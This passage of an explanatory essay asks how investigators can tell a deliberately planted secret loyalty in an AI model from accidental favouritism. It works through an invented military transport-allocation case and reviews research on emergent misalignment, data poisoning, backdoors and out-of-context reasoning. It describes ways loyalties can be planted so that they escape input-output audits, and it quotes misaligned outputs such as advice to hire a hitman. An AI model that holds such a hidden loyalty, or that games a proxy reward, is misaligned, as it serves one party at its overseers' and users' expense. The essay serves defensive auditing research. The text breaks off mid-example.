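# Telling Sabotage from Accidental Generalization When an AI Model Favours One Faction

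## What a planted loyalty is, and what else could look like one

An artificial intelligence (AI) model has a planted loyalty when someone has deliberately trained it to favour one person, organization or state and kept this secret. The favoured party is called the principal. Most of the literature calls this a "secret loyalty". A model can also come to favour a principal without anyone intending it, because of the data it learned from; this is an accidental loyalty. The two can look the same from outside. For example, a planning tool might move one commander's requests up the queue because a saboteur trained it to, or because someone chose its training files carelessly.

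### How a model comes by its behaviour

In ordinary software, a programmer who wants urgent requests to come first writes a rule for it, and an inspector can later find that line of code. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, contrast this with large AI systems, which learn their behaviour from patterns in training data. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, consists of billions of numbers called weights, so an inspector who opens the file will not find such a rule written there.

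Training sets the weights in small steps. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The program then computes the loss, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next word. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The program uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, then moves every weight a little in that direction. In pretraining, developers repeat this over trillions of words, which produces a model that can continue almost any text. In post-training, they turn it into a useful assistant, partly with curated examples and partly with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program scores whole answers using a rule called the reward function and adjusts the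 weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on discharge letters, and a staff college might use operation orders. When the examples cover one limited task or subject, this is called narrow fine-tuning. It costs little because the model already handles language and needs only adjustment. The adjustment can also change what the model does outside the task, because the same weights produce everything the model writes.

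The loss measures how well the model predicts the examples, regardless of the reasons behind them. Suppose every high-priority request in a set of records is both urgent and from the same command. "Urgent requests rank high" and "this command's requests rank high" then predict the records equally well, and training may strengthen either pattern, or both. Whoever assembled the records may not have noticed that they contained two patterns.

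Training gives a model dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way if a certain situation arises, even if it never does. In a language model, a disposition makes a certain kind of answer more likely given a certain kind of prompt (the text the model receives). Having a disposition is different from having information. According to a reply to one reader in the discussion under Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026), a leading model already contains a good picture of the Chinese Communist Party, its goals and how an agent loyal to it would behave. Kwon argues that the hard part for an attacker is to instil a robust tendency to pursue those goals. A model is therefore not loyal to a general merely because it can describe the general's interests in detail.

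### The definition, and the clause about intent

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, argue that technical researchers should treat secret loyalties as a danger distinct from other attacks on AI systems. Forethought, a research organization, gives their definition in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short notice about the paper. Under this definition, someone must have "intentionally caused" the model to serve a particular actor, and the model's leaning must be undisclosed.

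The condition about disclosure excludes open favouritism. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, distinguish secretly loyal systems from "singularly loyal" ones, which obey only the head of state or other leader who arranged their loyalty. A planning model whose published instructions favour one command over others has no secret loyalty, however unfair the instructions are.

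A planted loyalty differs from an accidental one in that someone intended it, but published definitions do not always require intent. The abstract of the paper by Kwon and colleagues describes a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure, and does not mention how the model came to be that way. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* likewise bases its definition on concealment from "other legitimate actors, including the AI developer". Under definitions this loose, a loyalty that arose by accident and that nobody noticed could qualify. An auditor who finds undisclosed favouritism has therefore found a secret loyalty in the abstract's sense, but has not yet shown the intent that would justify accusing anybody.

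Behaviour alone can never establish the stricter kind of planted loyalty, which requires intent. Two technicians could fine-tune the same model on the same files with the same settings, one because the files were the tidiest available and the other because he had noticed that they favoured a friend's unit. The finished models can have identical weights, so any test would give the same result on both, even though only the second technician planted a loyalty. Behaviour can still make intent more or less probable. If the favouritism appeared only after an obscure password, for example, the tidiness of the files would be a poor explanation. But proof of intent has to come from evidence outside the model about what people did and why.

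Planted loyalties also vary along two scales that the paper uses, according to Forethought's notice. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to the model's continuous assessment of context. Action breadth runs from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model judges useful to the principal. Kwon and colleagues state that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download), and that these loyalties escape auditors who see only the model's inputs and outputs.

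### Origin and content

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, separates two matters that discussions of the subject often run together. Its topic is "schemer motivations", meaning aims that might lead a model to deceive the people overseeing it. Origin concerns whether an attacker inserted the motivation or training produced it by accident. Content concerns whether the motivation is loyalty to a principal or something else. Crossing the two gives four cells, each with an example from the post:

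| | Loyalty to a principal | Some other motivation |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | An employee of an AI lab tampers with post-training data to make the model loyal to that employee | An extremist poisons pretraining data to insert an ideology |
| **Accidental** | A badly designed reward function leaves the model with a fixed loyalty to the chief executive | The model develops a drive for self-preservation during reinforcement learning |

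Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model harmful or deceptive across many subjects, belongs in the lower right cell. The attribution problem is in the left-hand column, where the cells have the same content and differ only in origin.

The post's author thinks that inserted motivations tend to be loyalties and accidental ones tend to be something else. If so, finding a loyalty would itself be evidence of an attacker. But the author gives no tally of cases to support this estimate. It seems weakest for a model trained largely on one party's files, since the author also thinks a loyalty is less incriminating the more prominent its principal is in the training data.

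The LessWrong post also describes several forms that loyalty can take. A model may work out what the principal wants and promote it at others' expense. It may perform better, or ignore restrictions, when a task seems to come from the principal. Or it may flatter the principal and trust the principal's word too much. A footnote narrows the idea using the example of a principal who cares about animal welfare. A model that values animal welfare for its own sake will often help that principal, but it is secretly loyal, in the post's sense, only if it promotes animal welfare because the principal wants it. So a tendency that benefits someone is weaker evidence of loyalty than it first appears.

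### Three questions to keep apart

An inquiry into a suspect model has to establish what the model does, what caused it to do so, and whether anyone meant it to. Investigators can test the finished model to study its behaviour, and use training files, logs and repeat training runs to investigate the cause. To judge intent, they need evidence about the people involved, including messages, access records, interviews and possible motives.

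Answering one of these questions does not settle the next. Someone may deliberately choose a dataset without knowing that it will produce favouritism. An attacker may also try to plant a loyalty and fail. According to the LessWrong post, the attacker has to solve a version of the alignment problem, the problem of giving a model the goal one wants it to have. An attacker who fails at this may believe that the model is loyal when it has acquired some other aim, in which case there was a culprit and an attack but no planted loyalty.

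Mixed histories are harder to classify. Suppose favouritism arises by accident, and an officer who benefits from it discovers it and keeps quiet. The officer did not cause the favouritism, so the definition requiring that a loyalty be "intentionally caused" does not cover the case. The concealment is still deliberate and may be a serious offence. A finding of "accidental" therefore clears people of planting the loyalty but does not settle what they did once they knew about it.

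### An invented case and its rival explanations

The following case, including its names and numbers, is invented. A headquarters allocates transport aircraft among four commands. Its staff fine-tune a language model on 6,000 old planning records, each containing a request, the staff's assessment and the final priority. All the records come from Harrow Command, the only one that kept complete digital files. The staff then use the model to rank requests from all four commands. Some weeks later, reviewers assemble 20 pairs of requests, each pairing one from Harrow with one from another command that they judge equal in urgency, cost and risk. The model ranks Harrow's request first in 15 of the 20 pairs.

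**Chance.** A model with no leaning would put Harrow first 15 or more times out of 20 with a probability of about 2 percent. That result is weaker evidence of a leaning if the reviewers looked for many patterns. If they checked forty unrelated ones, such as region, type of unit and rank of the requester, the probability that at least one would reach 15 by luck is about 57 percent. The reviewers can test whether the result was luck by drawing a larger, fresh sample. If Harrow came first in 150 of 200 new pairs, luck would produce such a result less than once in a billion trials. Chance may still have played a part during training, because training programs usually present examples in random order. A second run on the same 6,000 records might give a model with a weaker tilt, or none.

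**Ambiguous instructions** can make a model favour one faction even if its weights hold no loyalty. Operators usually place standing instructions, called the system prompt, before each user's request. If these tell the model to "support the main effort", and a background document in the prompt describes Harrow as the main effort of last year's exercise, the model may favour Harrow because it is following a loosely written instruction. Whoever wrote the instruction did so deliberately but probably didn't intend this effect, and clearer wording should remove the favouritism.

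**Unintended generalization** is a change in behaviour outside the subject of the training data that nobody intended. Harrow may have had the most pressing mission in the years the records cover, so the model learned to link its name with high priority and applied that link to requests where it no longer holds. Or the model may have learned to treat Harrow's house style, such as its headings and abbreviations, as a sign of a sound request. In that case it would favour the style rather than Harrow, and would rank a Calder Command request just as high if a clerk retyped it in Harrow's format. It would then resemble the model that cares about animal welfare for its own sake.

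Someone may have tampered with the records by raising the priorities in a few hundred of them or adding forged ones. *Secretly Loyal AIs Threat Vectors and Mitigation Strategies* lists poisoned system prompts as well as poisoned post-training data, so the loyalty might also come from the model's instructions. Banerjee and Aarne report that Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to put a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, into models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. Attackers don't always need inside access. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used in training its R1 model, and the text later let users get past the model's safeguards. Neither result involved favouritism towards a command, but both make tampering a realistic explanation.

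These explanations can overlap. A saboteur who understands generalization could recommend Harrow's authentic records because he expects them to bias the model. The records would pass any check for falsified entries, and the bias would have the same technical cause as in an accidental case, so only his purpose would distinguish the two.

### What follows from the answer in a chain of command

A military staff assumes that its recommendations serve the whole force. If a ranking model favours one part of the force without anyone noticing, aircraft go to the wrong place, and the officers who sign the allocation do not know whose interests they are advancing. The number of places where this could happen has grown quickly. Banerjee and Aarne cite a rise in the potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts from $269 million to $4.3 billion between August 2022 and August 2023. Davidson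 and colleagues consider a more extreme future, in which AI systems replace soldiers. They argue that military power now depends on the cooperation of many people, which limits any leader who wants to seize control, and that machines loyal to one person would remove that limit.

The remedy depends on the cause. Access controls, code review and a second signature on changes can keep an attacker out of the training process, and the prospect of punishment may deter him. According to the LessWrong post, neither measure works against an accident, because nobody crossed a boundary and there is nobody to punish. If the headquarters treats an accident as sabotage, it may end the careers of the clerks who supplied Harrow's files and set the commands against one another, while the next model learns the same preference from the same records. If it treats sabotage as an accident, it may clean the data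 but leave the saboteur with his access.

Harrow's commander is an obvious suspect because he gains from the loyalty, but he may know nothing about it. An aide could have acted without orders, or a foreign service could have planted a loyalty to Harrow so that its discovery would divide the staff. Investigators who identify the principal know whom the model's behaviour favours, but they still have to find the cause and any culprit.

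## How training on one narrow task changes behaviour everywhere

The staff who fine-tuned the Harrow model can blame their records only if training on a narrow set of examples can change what a model does on other subjects. Researchers have shown this most clearly with emergent misalignment, in which the model becomes harmful or deceptive more widely. The experiments used civilian models, and none involved loyalty to anybody. They matter here because the researchers knew exactly what was in the training data and were still surprised by the result.

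### The insecure-code experiment

In the *Nature* article *Training large language models on narrow tasks...*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in a February 2025 preprint. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered only with code that contained a security flaw. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned the flaws. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code copies it and then lets anyone on the computer alter it. According to the article's *Peer Review File*, the researchers also removed all comments from the code and checked the variable names so that no obvious hacking terms remained.

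The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80 percent of new programming requests. The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored user might try. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm and for coherence, so the team could discard incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave harmful answers 20 percent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humanity, and one advised a user with marital trouble to hire a hitman. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

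These rates depend heavily on the questions. One of the journal's referees noted that on a further set of 48 questions, chosen in advance, the rates fell to around 3 percent or less for every model except GPT-4o. The team replied that GPT-4.1 did much worse on those questions, and that the exact size of the effect mattered less than its existence. That is a fair answer for a paper announcing a discovery, but an investigator who wants to know how probable an accident is also needs the size.

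*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect more widely. The team fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and tested them with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data. Their score is (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is the rate of a misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A model that goes from 20 to 60 percent scores 0.5, half of the possible rise. Averaged over datasets and behaviours, the models scored from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to their size. On the eight original questions, models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00, although their scores for discrimination had shifted by 0.18. So the same data can change one model a lot and another hardly at all, and a short list of questions can miss a change. The team ran each combination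 of model and dataset only once, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs.

### Same code, different request

Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code model with three others, none of which showed similar misconduct. They trained the first on the same requests, but with secure code as the answers. They trained the second to comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse, a procedure called jailbreak fine-tuning. They trained the third on the same insecure code and changed only the user's messages, which openly asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching.

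The result with openly requested flaws is the most informative, because the code in the answers was the same as when the flaws were unrequested. If bad code alone corrupted the model, it would have done so in both cases, but it did so only when the flaws were unrequested. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent made the difference. An assistant that slips a flaw into a trusting user's program looks malicious, whereas one that supplies the flaw on request is doing its job. The training examples don't have to state either motive. Training raises the probability of the recorded answer, and a model can make an unrequested flaw more probable by writing more as a malicious author would. A helpful author would also write a flaw that the user asked for, so training on those examples should do little to push the model towards malice.

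A referee in the *Peer Review File* thought this assumed too much about the model. Wording about education might act as a strong benign cue that holds back the wider change, without the model representing anyone's motive. The reply cited later findings that subtly bad advice has a slightly stronger effect than blatantly bad advice, and that misaligned models contain internal features resembling characters. Neither finding directly tests the referee's alternative. A direct test would keep the classroom vocabulary but make the user's purpose plainly malicious. On either reading, investigators who look only at the answers in a dataset, and skip the requests, can miss what determined the outcome.

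Even lists of numbers can produce the effect. The same team instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences. They then deleted the instruction and kept 14,927 of the exchanges, so someone reading the dataset would see number sequences but no sign of the instruction. Many exchanges contained numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o fine-tuned on them gave harmful answers to the eight questions, most often when the question imitated the format of the training data. Fine-tuning on numbers from a model given a benign instruction, or none, had almost no such effect.

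### Bad advice and the "toxic persona"

In June 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, extended the result to everyday advice. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. They gave every question a correct answer, a blatantly wrong one and a subtly wrong one, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers. Training on wrong answers in any subject made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. After training on bad car maintenance advice, a model asked for quick ways to make money proposed robbing a bank. Rewarding wrong answers through reinforcement learning had the same effect. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so the researchers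 concluded that general misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

The team varied the share of incorrect answers while keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice was subtly wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75 percent of its dataset. If favouritism followed a similar rule, a few hundred odd entries among Harrow's 6,000 records would be too few to produce it by accident. That comparison is loose, and Wang and colleagues warn that deliberate poisoning can work with much smaller shares. The origin of the data also mattered. Language models wrote nearly all of these datasets. With text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Old planning records were also written by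 people, so the headline rates probably overstate the effect such records would have.

To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers examined its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a small number of "features" from a set of 2.1 million. Many features respond to a recognizable kind of text. The researchers compared the features before and after fine-tuning and selected the thousand whose activity had increased most. They then added each one to the activations of the original GPT-4o, a technique called steering, to see which would cause harmful answers.

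Ten features had a strong effect on behaviour. The researchers named the strongest the "toxic persona" because, in ordinary pretraining text, it responded to the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The amount it grew distinguished every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. It grew even when only 5 percent of the data was bad and the models' answers to the test questions still showed no harm.

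This would be a useful early warning, but the conditions were favourable. The team already knew what misconduct to look for, had questions that elicited it, and could compare the model with a copy saved just before a brief fine-tuning. An auditor who suspects an unknown loyalty in a model with a long training history may have none of these advantages.

### Undoing the change

Emergent misalignment is also easy to suppress. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on secure ones. Within 35 steps (120 examples by their count, though their summary says 200), the rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. Training it on correct health advice instead, which has nothing to do with code, lowered the rate to 0.5 percent. But retraining seems to have reduced the broader misalignment more thoroughly than the tendency to write insecure code.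 The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. On a wider test, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how quickly models recover. In its experiments, too, a handful of good examples at first seemed to erase the misalignment, but differences in answer length explained most of this effect. Once the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the content, they could switch models repeatedly between misalignment and alignment. They regard the whole phenomenon as more brittle than earlier work implied.

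None of these studies tried the same treatment on a planted loyalty, so investigators cannot yet use a quick recovery to tell whether a behaviour was accidental. A headquarters that continues to fine-tune a suspect model on new records should keep an untouched copy of the weights, because the extra training may suppress the behaviour before anyone has studied it.

### Why the change does not stay narrow

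Researchers disagree about why a model trained to write flawed code learns something broader. In principle, it could change only how it writes code.

The persona account comes from Wang and colleagues. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of author, including malicious and sarcastic ones. During fine-tuning on bad answers, strengthening one of these characters makes those answers more probable and so lowers the loss. The character's opinions and habits on other subjects grow stronger too. To misbehave only in code, the model would have to learn the same change plus a condition that switches it off elsewhere, and the training data never penalize the model for lacking that condition. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) cites work on models' internals which found that narrow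 harmful training moves a model more easily towards general misalignment than towards misconduct confined to one subject.

If this account is right, very different datasets should strengthen the same internal features, and the resulting misconduct should have a recognizable character. The toxic persona feature fits the first prediction well, but the second holds only partly. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code tended more to talk about control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice gave users harmful recommendations. No single feature reproduced the behaviour of any of these models. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models in which both models gave harmful answers to the eight questions at the same rate. In half of the pairs, the two models' scores for at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by 0.28 or more. To explain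 these differences, the account needs a mixture of characters, which makes its predictions less definite.

**The inferred-role account** comes from the control with requested code. It holds that each training example is a clue to what sort of assistant would answer that request in that way, and that training strengthens the role that best fits the clues. It predicts that the surrounding context can change the outcome even if the answers stay the same, as happened in that control. It also suggests that subtle errors do at least as much damage as blatant ones, since an absurd answer could pass for a joke, while a subtle error looks like an attempt to mislead. Wang and colleagues did find slightly more misalignment after subtle errors, though their grading rules, which set satirical answers aside as incoherent, may have contributed.

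These two accounts are compatible, because the persona account describes what changes inside the model and the inferred-role account describes which examples cause the change. Under both, a model trained on Harrow's records might acquire a general outlook, such as that of a Harrow staff officer, rather than a rule about aircraft. Under the inferred-role account, stating a reason for each priority should limit this, because the records would then show an impartial planner responding to circumstances.

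**The shared-token account** attributes the spread to tokens that prompts on unrelated subjects have in common, without assuming characters or motives. A token is a word or fragment of a word, the unit in which a model reads text. The shared tokens include the markers that open the user's turn and the assistant's. These were present in every bad example, so training can attach the new behaviour to them, and it then carries over to every other conversation. A 2026 paper named this idea the "Piggyback Hypothesis". It predicts that misconduct will be strongest where a prompt most resembles the training prompts in form, whatever its subject, and will weaken if the shared tokens change.

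Several results fit the idea that fine-tuning changes behaviour on new prompts through features they share with the training prompts. When Betley and colleagues asked their eight questions in a format that required answers in Python code, harmful answers increased in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. A Qwen model that had only been pretrained before it was fine-tuned on code answered every question with code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared activations on training and test prompts. The more the two sets of activations overlapped before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning changed them. Zhang and colleagues report in conference slides that activations from before fine-tuning predicted between 22 and 52 percent of the variation in later alignment scores. They examined one layer of the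 network at a time and did not isolate the tokens common to all prompts, so their work supports the general idea of shared prompt features more than the specific claim about tokens.

However, shared tokens don't easily explain the control results. The conversation markers were the same whether or not the user had asked for flawed code, but only unrequested flaws led to broad misconduct. Shared tokens may explain where a new behaviour appears, but not why training on insecure code leads to malice when training on secure code does not.

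Three findings count against the simpler explanation preferred by the referee in the *Peer Review File*, that fine-tuning only removes a model's safety training. The jailbreak-tuned models lost their refusals without becoming broadly misaligned, the insecure-code models usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, and emergent misalignment also appeared in models that had never had safety training. Earlier work did show that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so a narrow dataset could plausibly disable refusal everywhere.

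Nobody has yet settled which account is right. Domingues and colleagues point out that the supporters of each account have used different code, data, models and training settings, so their results cannot be compared.

### What the structure of the data decides

An investigator needs to know where a learned behaviour is likely to reappear. To study this, Askin and colleagues built datasets that crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They misaligned a model on one of the twelve combinations and tested it on all of them. Misalignment carried over readily between subjects within the same task. For example, a model trained to tutor badly in medicine was likely to tutor badly in finance. Misalignment carried over less readily between tasks, even within the same subject. The carryover between advice and tutoring was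 strong, perhaps because both can involve telling the user what to do. Models also gave more plausible but harmful answers to questions that left more room for them.

If favouritism follows the same pattern, a model trained on Harrow's records to rank transport requests would be more likely to favour Harrow when ranking requests for fuel or spare parts than when summarizing a report on aircraft. Tests that keep the subject of transport but change the task could then miss the favouritism.

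The team also trained small models from scratch on an artificial language, to control everything the models had ever seen. The new behaviour spread more widely when a model was fine-tuned on a task it had already learned well than on one it had barely mastered. For the hardest task, raising the share of "misaligned" examples in pretraining from 32.5 to 100 percent roughly doubled the spread to other subjects, from about 7 to 15 percent. The same change made little difference for the easiest task. The artificial answers had no moral content, so these results are about how behaviour spreads, not about malice. They suggest that the effect of an innocent dataset can depend partly on the model's training before fine-tuning.

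Bad behaviour can also pass from one model to another through examples that look harmless. Askin and colleagues misaligned a "teacher" model, had it answer benign prompts, and filtered out any bad answers. They then trained a "student", which started from the same original model, on the answers that remained. In one set of runs, the teachers gave misaligned answers 83 percent of the time and their students 58 percent, up from 7 percent before training. When the teachers solved mathematics problems instead, the students' rate was 26 percent. The teacher determined which subjects and tasks suffered most, and the choice of data determined how much of the teacher's behaviour the students picked up. Staff who let an existing model draft or tidy up their training records could import that model's leanings in the same way, and reading the records carefully would not reveal them.

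### Diffuse harm and a loyalty's beneficiary

There is a serious objection to applying these findings to a model that favours one commander. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as "diffuse, non-goal-directed" harm that appears across many subjects. A model that recommends a hitman in one conversation and praises Nazis in the next serves nobody, whereas a loyal model has to treat its principal differently from comparable parties, consistently enough for the principal to gain.

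The authors defended this description in the *Peer Review File*. They cited the variety of the misconduct and an experiment in which behaviour was much the same whether the prompt mentioned winning points or losing them. They argued that a model pursuing a goal should have behaved differently in the two cases. The referee was not persuaded, and maintained that the model infers a hidden objective during training and applies it elsewhere. The authors answered that the internal evidence points to character traits, which they consider very different from objectives.

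The objection is a good reason not to use the 20 percent of answers that turned harmful after training on insecure code to estimate how often ordinary records would leave a model partial to one command. It is weaker against the mechanisms, because pretraining text includes partisans and loyal subordinates as well as villains, and prompts share tokens whatever the new behaviour is. The experiments also didn't test for favouritism. The eight questions never offer a choice between two comparable parties, and none of the eight misbehaviours that Domingues and colleagues measured is favouritism towards a named person, unit or state.

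Investigators can also use this objection to test whether emergent misalignment caused the Harrow model's behaviour. If it did, the model should misbehave in other ways too, such as by giving reckless advice or deceiving its users. Good conduct on everything except Harrow's requests would be evidence against that explanation, but not against unintended generalization as a whole, which need not involve malice.

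## How a model could come to favour one side by accident

Harmless data could lead in four ways to a model that singles out one party rather than misbehaving towards everyone. The model might infer from scattered facts that one side deserves preference, learn that pleasing one office earns a good grade, identify with whoever made it, or inherit a preference from another model whose output was in its training data. Researchers have demonstrated parts of each route, mostly with toy subjects such as cities and animals.

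### Conclusions from scattered facts

Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts that are scattered through the training data and absent from the prompt. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) is a clear early demonstration. The researchers gave five large cities meaningless labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short examples, each giving the distance or direction between a labelled city and a known one. One example put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney. They left out known cities within 2,000 km of the labelled city, because a short distance to a neighbour would have revealed which city it was. They also added noise so that the model could not match the distances to figures it had memorized in pretraining.

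To identify Paris, the model had to combine examples that never appeared together, because each one leaves many possible locations. A place 16,900 km from Sydney could be anywhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third is usually enough to tell which point is right.

After training, the researchers asked the models which city the label stood for, without giving distances in the prompt or letting them reason in writing. Across ten training runs, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time on average. They could also use the answer to choose the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, giving the correct dish a probability of 57 percent. An unmodified GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the city task when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead. The fine-tuned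 models therefore probably worked out the cities during training, not while answering.

Another task in the paper, closer to learning from a planning archive, suggests that a model can learn a statistical bias that no single record reveals. The models saw individual tosses of biased coins. Telling a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time, at 90 percent confidence, takes at least 122 tosses. The models often stated the bias wrongly, but for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models, the probabilities they gave to the possible answers were enough to work out which coin they had seen.

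In the invented Harrow case, one record might show that Harrow Command guards a river crossing, another that all four commands receive fuel over it, and a third that closing it once halted an exercise. No record contains a rule that Harrow's requests deserve precedence, but the model could still infer one and keep applying it after the crossing was no longer important.

The city experiment supports only part of this story, because its examples all concerned the same kind of fact, and chaining different facts is harder. In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as "Pangolin", which answers in German. When a prompt named the chatbot, the largest GPT-3 model behaved as described 17 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent before fine-tuning. This worked only if the training data included many paraphrases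 of each description. When the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, the model had to combine two facts, and no model scored above 9 percent. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites other work in which models struggled to chain facts. The models in the 2023 study are now several generations old, and GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 at identifying the cities, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

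Berglund and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to favouritism. Two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of the same chatbots, and examples elsewhere in the training data agreed with one outlet more often than the other. When the more reliable outlet was right 75 percent of the time, the fine-tuned model repeated that outlet's version for 92 percent of the chatbots that had no examples. The model had learned which outlet to rely on from the outlets' track records alone. If follow-up notes in the archive usually confirm Harrow's claims of urgency, a model might similarly learn to rely on Harrow's claims more than Calder Command's. However, the experiment tested only what the model repeated, and nobody has shown that this kind of reliance affects how a model ranks competing requests.

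### From examples to an outlook

Models can sometimes describe a disposition that their training data only illustrated. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which models fine-tuned to choose the risky option could report "I am risky" when asked, although the training examples contained no description of the chooser. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained on the same data, which suggests that they have some information about themselves that is not in the data. So a model trained to put Harrow first might be able to report that it does, even if no record describes this tendency. It is unclear whether such a self-description influences the model's decisions on other tasks.

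There is better evidence that harmless-looking examples can shift a model's political answers on subjects the examples don't cover. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers that were factually defensible and passed content moderation. One set contained 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose, and another gave left-leaning answers to the same questions. They then tested each model on subjects absent from the training data, such as criminal justice and the environment. Training on the right-leaning set moved answers to the right on most of these subjects, and training on the left-leaning set moved them to the left. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

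Graham and colleagues also tried data that a business might use. Fifty answers about workplace policy, written in the style of a personnel consultant, moved the model left about 90 percent as far as the left-leaning economics set had. Sets of 62 answers on business and finance moved it about three quarters as far as the corresponding economics sets. Even answers written to be politically balanced moved the model to the right. A staff officer could therefore correctly judge each of the Harrow records to be fair and still misjudge their combined effect.

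The shift was much smaller in Google's Gemma-3. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data also reduced the shift. The left-leaning model kept about half of it, while the right-leaning model remained significantly shifted on only two of ten subjects.

A cultural association does not always carry over as expected. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one model to name teams from coastal American states as its favourites and another to name teams from the South. He expected the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both models' political answers changed substantially, but in similar ways and with no clear partisan direction. Terry suggests that the models may have just learned to express opinions, or become less coherent. His training answers were only team names, whereas Graham and colleagues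 used written explanations, which may carry more clues about the kind of person who would write them.

If planning records work like the longer answers, a model trained on Harrow's assessments might give extra weight to Harrow's type of mission. Like the model that values animal welfare for its own sake, it would then help any other command with that type of mission as much as it helps Harrow.

### When pleasing one office earns the reward

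Reinforcement learning could create favouritism even if the graders are honest. Suppose headquarters asks Harrow's planning office to grade 1,000 rankings because that office has staff to spare. Each ranking compares a Harrow request with one from another command. The model earns one point for putting the more urgent request first, and nothing otherwise. Because Harrow has the most pressing mission, its request really is more urgent in 900 cases.

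A model that always puts Harrow first earns an average of 0.90 points. A model that judges urgency from the text, and is right 85 percent of the time whichever command is asking, earns 0.85. Combining the two methods does not help, because Harrow is more likely to be the right choice even when the model reads the other command's request as more urgent. In 1,000 cases, that reading is correct 85 times (85 percent of the 100 cases where the other command is more urgent) and wrong 135 times (15 percent of the 900 where Harrow is). A model would score better by following its reading only if it judged urgency with more than 90 percent accuracy.

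The model has then learned a proxy, which matches the goal during training but may diverge from it later. If the graders also give Harrow the benefit of the doubt in close cases, the reward for favouring it grows, though none of them intends to make the model loyal. Graham and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models exploit correlations that hold for most cases but fail for minorities. No experiment has yet shown a model becoming loyal to a grading office in this way.

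The closest demonstration is a toy experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model to write film reviews using this reward:

reward = positive sentiment (from 0 to 1) + 10 if the answer is in German

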